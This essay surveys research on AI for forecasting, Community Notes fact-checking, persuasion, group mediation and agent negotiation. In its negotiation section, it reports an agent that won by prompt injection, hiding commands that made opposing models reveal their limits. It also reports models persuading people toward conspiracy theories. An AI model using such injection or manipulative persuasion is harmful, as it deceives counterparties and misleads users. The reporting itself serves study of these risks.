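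The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges a flaw in the comparison. The human forecasts date from 2024, so people and AI answered different questions, and the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects the claim of parity. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, says AI has not equalled them in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small. It also quotes Metaculus saying that the Pros led "by a large margin" in every contest. That is a fair description of most of the earlier contests, but not of either contest in 2026.

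*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a more troubling objection, that a system can score well on some ForecastBench questions by staying close to the market price. These questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecaster sees the current price along with the question. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, 442 did worse on these questions than the price they were shown, and none did reliably better, not even the superforecasters. There may be no price to copy for a danger that only a few specialists have thought about.

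In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, and startups are already competing to build those systems. Forethought's test favours applications that the market will neglect, so a better all-purpose forecaster is a weak candidate for extra help. The case is stronger for forecasters built for kinds of question that rarely appear in forecasting tournaments.

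### Rare, distant and conditional questions

For *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, the journalist Roberts (2026) tested the startup Samaya's system for predicting company earnings, which beat Wall Street's estimates 40 times out of 50. Earnings are close to ideal for an AI forecaster, because thousands of companies have published them for decades and new results arrive every few months. Unprecedented dangers have no such record and no regular results to check forecasts against. Forethought concedes that base rates help least on some of the most important questions, and that current models often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything they were trained on.

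Slow feedback also makes it hard to tell a good forecaster of rare events from a bad one. One system might give each of a hundred unrelated dangers a 1% chance of happening in the next decade, while another gives each 0.1%. The chance that none of them happens is about 37% if the first system is right and about 90% if the second is. Ten years without any of them would therefore favour the second system by only about 2.5 to 1, although their estimates differ tenfold.

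Forecasts can be accurate on average but still wrong in the areas that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions from four platforms that pool people's forecasts. Overall, events happened about as often as the platforms had predicted, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were consistently too high or too low. The analysis covered collective forecasts rather than AI forecasts, but an AI that relies on such platforms could easily repeat their errors.

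AI progress seems to be one of the areas that forecasters predict poorly. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. AI had solved one by November. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

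Developers can get faster feedback by testing systems on past events that are too recent to be in their training data. Even then, a search engine may show the model a page updated after the event. The choice of questions can also hint at the outcome. People seldom write questions about crises that nobody noticed, so a question about a small bank in 2008 is a clue that something notable happened to it. Forethought suggests using models trained only on text from before a strict cut-off date. Researchers have tried this even with dates long ago, which could in principle test forecasts over decades, but Forethought notes that implementation details can cause problems.

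The slower alternative is to publish long-range forecasts now and wait. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three companies' AI systems, alongside the AI systems' reasoning. Readers can sort the questions by how far ahead they look. Preseen has a public forecast on whether the NASDAQ share index will fall at least 65% from its peak before the end of 2030. These records will be valuable eventually, but developers may get no feedback on a question about 2030 until then, and by that time they will have replaced the system that answered it.

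Decision makers also need *conditional* forecasts, which estimate how likely one thing is if another happens. For example, an official might want to know the chance of a pandemic with and without government funding for a vaccine programme. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They wouldn't guess whether current systems beat the average smart person at conditional forecasting, but they thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is working on a new test.

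Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Governments may fund vaccine programmes *because* a virus looks threatening. Pandemics would then be more likely where a programme exists, even though the programme helps. The official wants to know what effect the programme would have. To get closer to that, a forecaster can hold other facts fixed, such as how far the virus has already spread, and make a separate forecast for each combination. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. This method still fails if the forecaster leaves out a fact that matters.

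Researchers at the institute are studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and replay from there many times to see the effect, which nobody can do with history. Alexander admits that the game is much simpler than the world. He hopes the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting will be similar in both, though this has not yet been established.

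### Simulated scenarios and open-source intelligence

A probability is of little use to someone who hasn't yet thought of the right question, so Forethought sketches a tool for automated scenario planning, which would explore what might happen. The user describes a situation and something they might do about it. The system identifies the main actors, such as governments and companies, and uses a language model to simulate what each would do next. Another model acts as "game master" and predicts the consequences. After hundreds of runs, the system reports which outcomes were common and where a small change altered the result. Forethought gives the example of a user who asks about California seceding from the United States.

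Such a tool is much harder to check than a point forecast. If 300 out of 1,000 runs end in war, that 30% describes the models' behaviour, and it will match the real chance of war only if the game master judges consequences correctly. If the game master overestimates how often leaders back down, adding runs will make the estimate more precise but will not correct the error. Scenarios about 2030 cannot be properly tested until 2030, and even then at most one of them will have happened. Forethought proposes running the system on historical cases and comparing its near-term results with those of good forecasters, but accepts that neither would fully show whether the system had captured real causes or merely produced coherent stories.

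It still favors building simple versions. Planners have long used scenarios to broaden their thinking, and a tool could help them do that even if it predicted poorly. Someone preparing for a pandemic might notice that hospitals run out of staff before beds in many of the tool's scenarios, and could then check whether that is plausible. The danger is that a busy reader will treat a "30%" on the screen as a forecast.

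Forethought's other sketch is of a tool for open-source intelligence (OSINT), which means working out what is really going on now from public information such as company accounts, official statements and past behaviour. Analysts and investigative journalists do this well but slowly. The tool would let a reader click on any reported action to see a short account of who stood to gain and what the action suggests about the actors' hidden plans. It would keep a database of facts and earlier inferences about people and organisations, connect each news story to it, and summarise the most important points.

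A tool that weighs competing explanations of an event is hard to score because the true explanation may never come out. Forethought imagines a company that blames a hack on a foreign state while its competitors blame an insider, and a tool that gives the first explanation a 23% chance and the second 77%. Unless somebody confesses or investigators publish proof, nobody can score those numbers. People often most want such analysis when the actors hide the most, and wide use of the tool would give those actors more reason to choose carefully what they reveal. Forethought's best guess is that the tool would do more good than harm, though it is not confident. It suggests starting where motives are fairly plain and the facts emerge later, as with companies around their earnings reports, and making the system turn its theories into predictions that people can check. For example, a theory that a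 state is preparing for war might imply that it will call up reservists within two months.

### From a forecast to a decision

A forecast lowers risk only if it leads someone to act differently. Suppose a measure costs $10 million and would prevent a $200 million loss if an outbreak happened. It is worth buying whenever the chance of the outbreak is above 5%. A better forecast that raises the estimate from 8% to 12% would not change the decision, because the measure was already worth buying. Raising the estimate from 3% to 8% should change it, even if the improvement adds less to the forecaster's score in a tournament.

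De Neufville thinks decision makers often don't know what to do with the probability of a single outcome. They also need to know why it is likely and what would make it less so, and they want to compare several options. Alexander estimates that hiring superforecasters to answer these questions costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system can answer one follow-up question after another, which may be a bigger advantage than accuracy, at least once it handles conditional questions well.

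Somebody inside the organisation must also be willing to act on the forecasts. Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main users at first, and says a particular person or group will have to stake their reputation and budget on the tool. Their incentives to do so are poor, because an official who spends heavily to guard against a disaster with a 10% chance of happening will look wasteful nine times out of ten, even if the spending was justified every time. A good track record should help, but existing track records mostly cover short-term questions, and officials who trust them too far could make worse decisions about long-term ones. Forethought also worries that the richest actors could buy the best forecasts and use them against everyone else.

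A system can even score worse because its warning led people to prevent the event. If it gives an outbreak a 30% chance and officials respond by preventing the outbreak, it scores 25 points lower than a rival that gave a 10% chance. Developers who train their systems purely on such scores would reward the weaker warning. Conditional forecasts avoid this because, when officials act, the developer can ignore the forecast of what would happen if nobody acted.

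Tournaments measure how accurate forecasts are, not whether anyone uses them. Founders of forecasting companies claim to have made money by trading on their forecasts, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Trading is the simplest use, since a trader can act on a probability alone, without persuading a committee. Organisations also want forecasts, since Good Judgment has paying clients for its human ones. Neither example is a documented case of a government or funder choosing differently because of an AI forecast, and the claim that these tools reduce existential risk depends on such cases. Funders of AI safety work may provide the first. Alexander thinks politicians are hard to convince, but that many people in AI safety already take forecasts seriously and could quickly start using them in decisions about policy and grants.

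Harford thinks something would be lost by handing forecasting over to AI completely. A planning exercise brings experts and decision makers together to think carefully about what could happen, and he cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation. An official who only reads the AI's forecast gets neither benefit. A ministry might do better to have its staff write down their own forecasts first and then debate where the AI's forecasts differ.

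## AI systems that check claims in public debate

A fact-checker has to reach people before a false claim spreads and convince some who would like it to be true. The largest trial of AI in this job is on X (formerly Twitter). Its Community Notes programme lets volunteers propose short notes on posts that may mislead readers, and other volunteers' ratings determine which notes the public sees. AI systems have also written notes since September 2025. According to the news site Indicator, eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

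### How a note gets published

AI writers for X's Community Notes choose posts from lists that X compiles from users' requests for notes and other hints, such as people asking the chatbot Grok whether a post is true. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme for X's owner, SpaceXAI, describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new AI writer must submit 50 test notes, which software checks for working links, abuse and opinion. Its daily limit then depends on its *hit rate*, the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A writer with 14 helpful notes and 4 unhelpful ones out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and may publish 50 notes a day. At 20%, the limit is 500. Human writers don't have to pass this test, and their average hit rate is about 1.4%.

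One early bot searched the web, drafted a note with the model Claude Sonnet 4, and then opened the cited page to check that it supported the note. It discarded notes on sarcastic posts. It also discarded notes claiming that something had not happened, because the model tended to make such claims after seeing only a few search results. In *World's First AI Community Note*, its builder, nathanpmyoung, says the bot wrote the first AI note that raters approved, and that a lead engineer at X credited it with this. Reports link the bot to a 2025 fellowship run by the Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit. The builder thanks the foundation for funding but doesn't mention the fellowship. The dates are consistent with that link, since the foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* ran from 14 July to 3 October and X admitted its first AI writer on 2 September.

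Human and AI notes go through the same scoring, which is not a simple vote. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the method under the programme's original name. An algorithm predicts how each rater *u* will rate each note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is how readily people in general rate notes helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n, so their product is positive when the two match. The note's helpfulness score, i_n, is the part of the rating that the other terms don't explain. The algorithm infers viewpoints only from past ratings, and in practice they correspond closely to the political left and right.

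To find all these values, the algorithm minimises the following total over all ratings:

Σ (actual − predicted)² + 0.15 × (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The last two terms penalise large values, and the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint. The algorithm therefore attributes most of the approval for a note to a shared viewpoint if that could explain why people liked it. In the 2022 version, a note became visible if it scored at least 0.40, counted as unhelpful if it scored −0.08 or below, and needed more ratings if it scored in between.

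Suppose every rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1, and μ + i_u is 0.3 for all of them. With these invented values held fixed, three notes with ten ratings each would score as follows.

| Ratings | Helpfulness score | Note's viewpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five raters from each side, all "helpful" | 0.69 | 0 | Visible |
| Ten raters from the +1 side, all "helpful" | 0.12 | 0.58 | Needs more ratings |
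| Five "helpful" from the +1 side, five "not helpful" from the −1 side | 0.20 | 0.50 | Needs more ratings |

The first two notes both have unanimous approval, but only the first has it from both sides.

This strictness keeps most notes hidden. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never display one. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) attribute the problem partly to giving all raters equal influence once the algorithm has accounted for their viewpoints, which slows agreement and lets careless or strategic raters distort the scores.

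### How AI notes compare with human ones

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months from November 2025. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters approved 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. However, the AI notes were at a disadvantage because X let the AI write about a post only after enough users had flagged it. Where a post had both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. Human notes therefore collected a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes, and the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings.

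To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, the AI note was rated higher in 15.8%, and the human note was rated higher in 13.2%. Raters more often credited the AI notes with good sources and less often called them biased, but they also more often said an AI note wasn't needed, typically because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Overall, the AI is about as good as the volunteers at writing notes, perhaps a little better, but worse at judging when a note is needed.

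X's own AI, the Community Writer, writes many more notes. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that became visible, while using only 22% of all ratings. It saves raters' time by predicting which posts are likely to get a successful note and by deleting its own notes when early ratings are poor. It also works from longer lists of posts, which include posts that fewer people have flagged. The median post is about ten hours old when it reaches the shortest list and three hours old when it reaches the longest. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed a note on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. The team that built it reported these figures, though X publishes the data.

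AI notes seem to add to human ones more than they replace them. Of the posts with a visible note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human notes. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes becoming visible each day has risen by 86% since AI systems began writing them.

Having people help the AI revise its notes has worked less well. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then rewrites in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines 19,146 versions of these notes. Revision raised their scores, but only 1.8% became visible, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. AI can write far more notes than volunteers have time to judge. The median collaborative note had only five raters, and most people who rated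 a first draft did not rate the second. Collaborative notes may also cover harder posts, since 76.5% of the posts had attracted no other kind of note.

### Accuracy and effect on sharing

Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is not quite the same as whether it is true. A 2024 study of notes about Covid vaccines found 97% of them entirely accurate, which offers some reassurance about notes in general. But that study predates AI writers, and neither Li and Bakker nor X's team had experts check the AI notes for accuracy. The closest substitute is the "incorrect" tag that raters can choose when they criticize a note. Among ratings below "helpful", raters gave AI notes this tag about as often as human ones (24.0% against 22.6%).

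Some of the known errors are basic, and human approval filters them out only for people who don't see the drafts. Raters blocked a note from one AI writer that treated Donald Trump's presidency as having ended in 2021. Another AI writer, a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle, had 174 approved notes in the autumn of 2025, more than any human contributor in Indicator's ranking. In October it proposed a note falsely stating that a new video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an article in the journalism magazine CJR, reports that raters never approved the note, but screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted.

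A visible note reduces sharing. When Twitter randomly showed notes to some users and not others, those who saw them were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the post. A later study found a 46% drop in reposts once a note was attached, and another found an average reduction in spread of 62%.

Notes come late, historically after about 80% of a post's engagement. If a post would have had 1,000 reposts, and a note appears after 800 of them and cuts the rest by 46%, it prevents 92 reposts, or about 9% of the total. If the note appeared after only 200, it would prevent 368. The average wait for a visible note fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025 (Fortune, 2025), but that is still far too slow for a viral rumour. Faster writing should help, but the note must still wait for raters, and none of these studies measured how much sharing the AI-written notes prevented.

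### Trust across political divides

Accuracy alone won't solve American fact-checkers' lack of public trust. In one survey, about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favoured one side. Wojcik and colleagues tested an algorithm that chooses notes based on agreement between raters with different viewpoints. Members of both parties found its choices more helpful than notes chosen by a large majority of raters, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. People who saw the algorithm's choices were also about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading claim, with no significant difference between the parties.

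Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, argue that AI should write notes but a varied group of people should keep deciding which ones appear. They see this human judgment as the source of the system's legitimacy. Public ratings also help, because anyone can download them and recompute a score. A 2024 study found that people trust notes with explanations tailored to a post more than generic warnings that it may be misleading.

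In Li and Bakker's trial, centrist and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.1 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. One possible reason is that the notes cite different sources. The AI cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for humans, who were far more likely to cite other posts on X.

Agreement across viewpoints can also fail as a test of truth. A true note stays hidden if one side refuses to accept it, and a false one can get through if both sides find it plausible. X trains one of the Community Writer's models on what raters have found helpful, which may worsen the problem by teaching the model to win approval in ways that have little to do with accuracy. Experts could find out whether this is happening by checking a random sample of visible notes. These checks would also help address the concern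 that X's owner now runs the platform, its most prolific fact-checker and the model behind that fact-checker.

### Chatbots that change minds

Unlike a note, which gives every reader the same few sentences, a chatbot can respond to one person's reasons for believing something. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, relative to people who discussed an unrelated topic with the model. The effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker judged 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims to be true.

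Language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. Across three experiments with 2,724 Americans, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, its case for the conspiracies was much weaker. A later conversation could also reverse the increase in belief.

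In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

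Truth has some advantage, since a model restricted to accurate claims is bad at arguing for a false theory. But whoever runs the model decides whether to restrict it, and a campaign that wants to mislead people has no reason to. Such a campaign can also seek out an audience, while a debunking chatbot mostly reaches believers only when they choose to use it.

### Tools beyond Community Notes

Notes of this kind exist only on social networks so far, but Forethought would like them to appear across the whole internet. An AI classifier would predict which notes readers of differing views would find helpful, so a note could appear before people had rated it. This would largely fix the delay, but it would leave the first decision to a machine. Forethought guesses that notes might cost between one and ten cents per post, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers.

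Vaintrob's system for grading pundits, which Forethought calls *reliability tracking*, would check public figures' factual claims against primary sources, their predictions against events, and their promises against what they did. Forecasters already have track records, and the system would create them for people who never agreed to be scored. Forethought says early prototypes exist. Many public statements are vague, which makes them hard to grade, and Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible meanings. Public figures could game the scores by deleting old mistakes or saying only dull, safe things, and some would sue over their scores.

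Another proposal is software that highlights manipulative rhetoric as people read, such as selective quotation or a citation that doesn't support the claim. The underlying technology exists, but Forethought knew of no product that worked smoothly when it wrote in December 2025. An hour's reading might contain 600 sentences. At five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) per call, checking them would use 3 million tokens, which would have cost from a dollar to hundreds of dollars. A tool that helps writers check their own drafts would be cheaper, and writers would have a reason to use it.

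*Provenance tracing* would let a reader follow a claim back through each citation to the original data. Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier, but errors would build up. If a system checks each link correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five links of a five-link chain right only about 77% of the time. The full system is still only a design, but a simple button that checks whether a cited paper supports a sentence could be useful on its own.

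Since people increasingly ask AI systems what is true, Forethought also wants public tests of the systems' honesty. In a "flip test", an evaluator might describe a dispute between the model's developer and another company, ask the model who is right, and then ask again with the names swapped. If the model favours its developer both times, it is biased. Developers already test for flattery, but Forethought wants an open set of tests covering many such faults, with rankings that journalists could use.

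### The link to existential risk

The Future of Life Foundation thinks work on AI for human reasoning "could be decisive in averting existential risk". Forethought argues that if lies are easy to expose, powerful people have less to gain from lying, and a society can settle into a habit of honesty. This would make it harder for someone to seize power by manipulating opinion, and easier for everyone to notice who is taking catastrophic risks.

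This is plausible, but it requires a long chain of effects. Checkers must reach enough people to change what public figures say, that change must improve what voters and officials believe about the largest dangers, and those beliefs must change decisions. The trials on X measured only the start of this chain, through reposts and agreement with single claims. Nobody has shown that notes changed a government's decision.

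The claims that matter most for existential risk are also poorly suited to this kind of checking. AI notes did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. Whether an AI system might escape human control is a disputed judgement about the future, and citing a source cannot settle it. Even in a pandemic, authoritative sources can be wrong. An AI that relied on the World Health Organization in 2020 could have "corrected" people who rightly said that Covid spreads through the air. A checker built for such emergencies would need to show how strong the evidence is and withdraw notes quickly when the evidence changes. The trials on X have not tested either ability.

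## AI systems that mediate and negotiate

Community Notes picks out short texts that people with opposing views find helpful. The Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind, is meant to write such texts. It takes a small group's opinions on a disputed question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and drafts a statement that the whole group might endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in the UK. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

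### How the Habermas Machine works

Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words. A language model combines the opinions into many candidate statements. A second model, called a *personalised reward model*, uses each participant's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the top few statements.

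The participants then rank these statements themselves and write critiques of the winner. The first model uses the critiques to draft new candidates, and the group votes again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the system's success to the simulated election. The election counts only the order of preferences, so a participant gains nothing by exaggerating how much she dislikes an option. She could still write a more extreme opinion than she holds to try to pull the statement her way.

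### What the trials found

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received some training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. They also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for their greater length. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would compare with a professional.

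The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20 points, and one that splits 4–1 scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average after AI mediation, equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion. In one set of trials, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not become less divided. Views also converged in rounds where participants preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from private mediation in general rather than from AI.

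The system's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of divided groups on average. The first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%, which rose to 36% after the critiques. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and for easier entry for asylum seekers from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements caused these shifts. Even so, if three one-hour sessions can shift views this much, whoever trains the mediator could have a lot of influence. The system also does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement.

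Several critics object to the system's goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted people to organise deliberation around consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. The developers answer that a group statement can record disagreement as well as agreement. That defence is reasonable for five people, but the follow-up paper warns that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages.

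All these results come from the team that built the system. No independent group seems to have repeated the main experiment, and no assembly with real power seems to have used the system.

Separate evidence suggests that AI can help groups make better decisions as well as reach agreement. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. An AI facilitator, which was not given the right answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon. Of the groups with a facilitator, 56.5% chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% of those without one. The experiment did not include human facilitators. Members earned a bonus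 only if all three chose the best candidate, so nobody had a reason to hide information.

### Delegates and a neutral mediator

A mediator saves less time if every participant still has to read and respond to each proposal. The AI delegates that Vaintrob imagines would take over that work, and Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* adds a separate neutral system between them. Suppose two neighbouring countries are negotiating over fishing quotas and port fees. The process might go as follows:

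1. Each delegate reads the background documents and asks its country's officials about anything unclear, such as how much fish they would give up for lower fees.
2. The delegate considers how the other side is likely to behave and chooses a strategy.
3. It privately tells the mediator what its country wants. The mediator can use this information but must not pass it on.
4. The mediator searches for packages that both sides would like. It might discover that one country cares mostly about fish and the other mostly about fees, which neither would admit openly.
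5. The delegates bring the best proposal back to their officials and explain how hard it would be to get more. They also check with the officials along the way if an important question comes up that they cannot answer confidently.
6. The officials accept the proposal, reject it or ask for changes.

A trusted third party could run the mediator. For higher stakes, Forethought suggests cryptographic security and code that anyone can inspect, but says the security needed does not exist yet. No one knows how to make sure that an AI delegate serves its user's deeper interests instead of telling the user what they want to hear. Forethought suggests practising on small matters, such as the office thermostat.

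The public platform Habermolt shows how hard it can be for an AI agent to represent someone faithfully. An agent interviews each user, keeps notes on their views, and then joins debates while the user is away. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found that opinions the agents wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions they wrote after interviewing users about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of 91 revised an opinion. An agent that misrepresents its user may therefore keep doing so unnoticed.

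AI could also settle disputes after a deal. In Forethought's design for automated arbitration, the parties name an AI adjudicator in their contract and confirm that it has understood the terms. If they later disagree, the adjudicator collects documents, interviews both sides, simulates a debate between reasonable viewpoints and gives a reasoned decision. It might also release money the parties had set aside for this purpose. The loser could pay a small fee for a second look or a larger one for a human review, or could go to court.

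Cheap AI arbitration could make it worthwhile to enter into many small agreements that are now too risky. However, current systems struggle with conflicting evidence about events in the physical world, and nobody can yet prove that an AI adjudicator is neutral. Forethought suggests running one alongside ordinary arbitration, with only the human decision counting, to build a record for judging the AI's performance.

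### When AI agents bargain with each other

MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI to negotiate deals with suppliers. Many of these deals are too small for a person to negotiate one by one, so the AI handles negotiations that would not otherwise happen.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings. After a short interview with each person, the agents worked without human approval and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Most participants said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

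Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a strong model, Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got about $2.68 more as a seller and paid about $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. But people gave the two models' deals almost identical fairness ratings. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results from Haiku. Users' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a delegate has served them well.

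In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five models released in 2025. Each side had a secret limit on the price it could accept. The strongest negotiator, OpenAI's o3, took 77% of the gains when selling and 47% when buying, and closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost and then lowered its price. In some cases no price could benefit both sides, so the right decision was to walk away. When o3 was the buyer in these cases, it pushed GPT-4.1 into selling at a loss 11.5% of the time.

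But a stronger model does not always get a larger share of the gains. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Within one company's range, the more capable model tended to do better. Across companies, Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the gains when selling, despite its high general ability. The split depended far more on how patient the prompts told each side to be, which explained about 90% of the variation. Capability protected more reliably against bad deals. The weakest models accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

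An earlier study, *LLM Rationalis?*, found that AI negotiators adapted poorly to their circumstances and that more capable models were no better at negotiating. In the later experiments, however, more capable models were at least better at avoiding losses.

AI agents can also manipulate one another in ways that would not work on people. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for negotiating agents, then had the agents negotiate with each other. The preprint covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the published version covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan. Friendly agents reached more deals, but forceful agents got better terms in the deals they reached. The agent that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, hiding commands in its messages that the other model treated as instructions. These commands made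 opponents reveal the terms they would accept, and the agent then pressed for those terms. Its opponents rated it among the worst 4% of all agents to deal with. The overall winner prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and had safeguards against leaking its plans.

Every agent in that contest ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and newer models may be harder to trick. Still, when a delegate has been given its user's true limit, the other side has a strong reason to look for new tricks to extract it.

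It is less clear that AI agents find more total value than people do. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several leading models achieved similar total gains in the same trading games. Liang and Xu's agents captured 95.4% of the possible gains before losses from delay, but they took about three rounds, compared with a theoretical ideal of 1.25. Under the experiment's assumptions, the delay destroyed 21–34% of the possible gains. A round between machines may take only seconds, so these losses would usually be much smaller in practice.

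### The incentive to misreport

Even a perfectly secure and impartial mediator faces a limit that the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. Suppose a buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them, and neither can be sure that a trade would benefit both. No set of rules can then guarantee every worthwhile trade while also letting both sides act in their own interest, leaving neither worse off on average for taking part, and needing no outside money.

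A buyer can gain by telling a mediator that an item is worth less to them than it is. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values for the item are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Both report their values to the mediator, and if the buyer's number is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose also that the buyer's true value is 0.6 and the seller is honest. If the buyer is honest too, they trade 60% of the time at an average price of 0.45, so the buyer's expected gain is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. If the buyer claims a value of 0.4, they trade only 40% of the time, but the average price falls to 0.3, and the buyer's expected gain rises to 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

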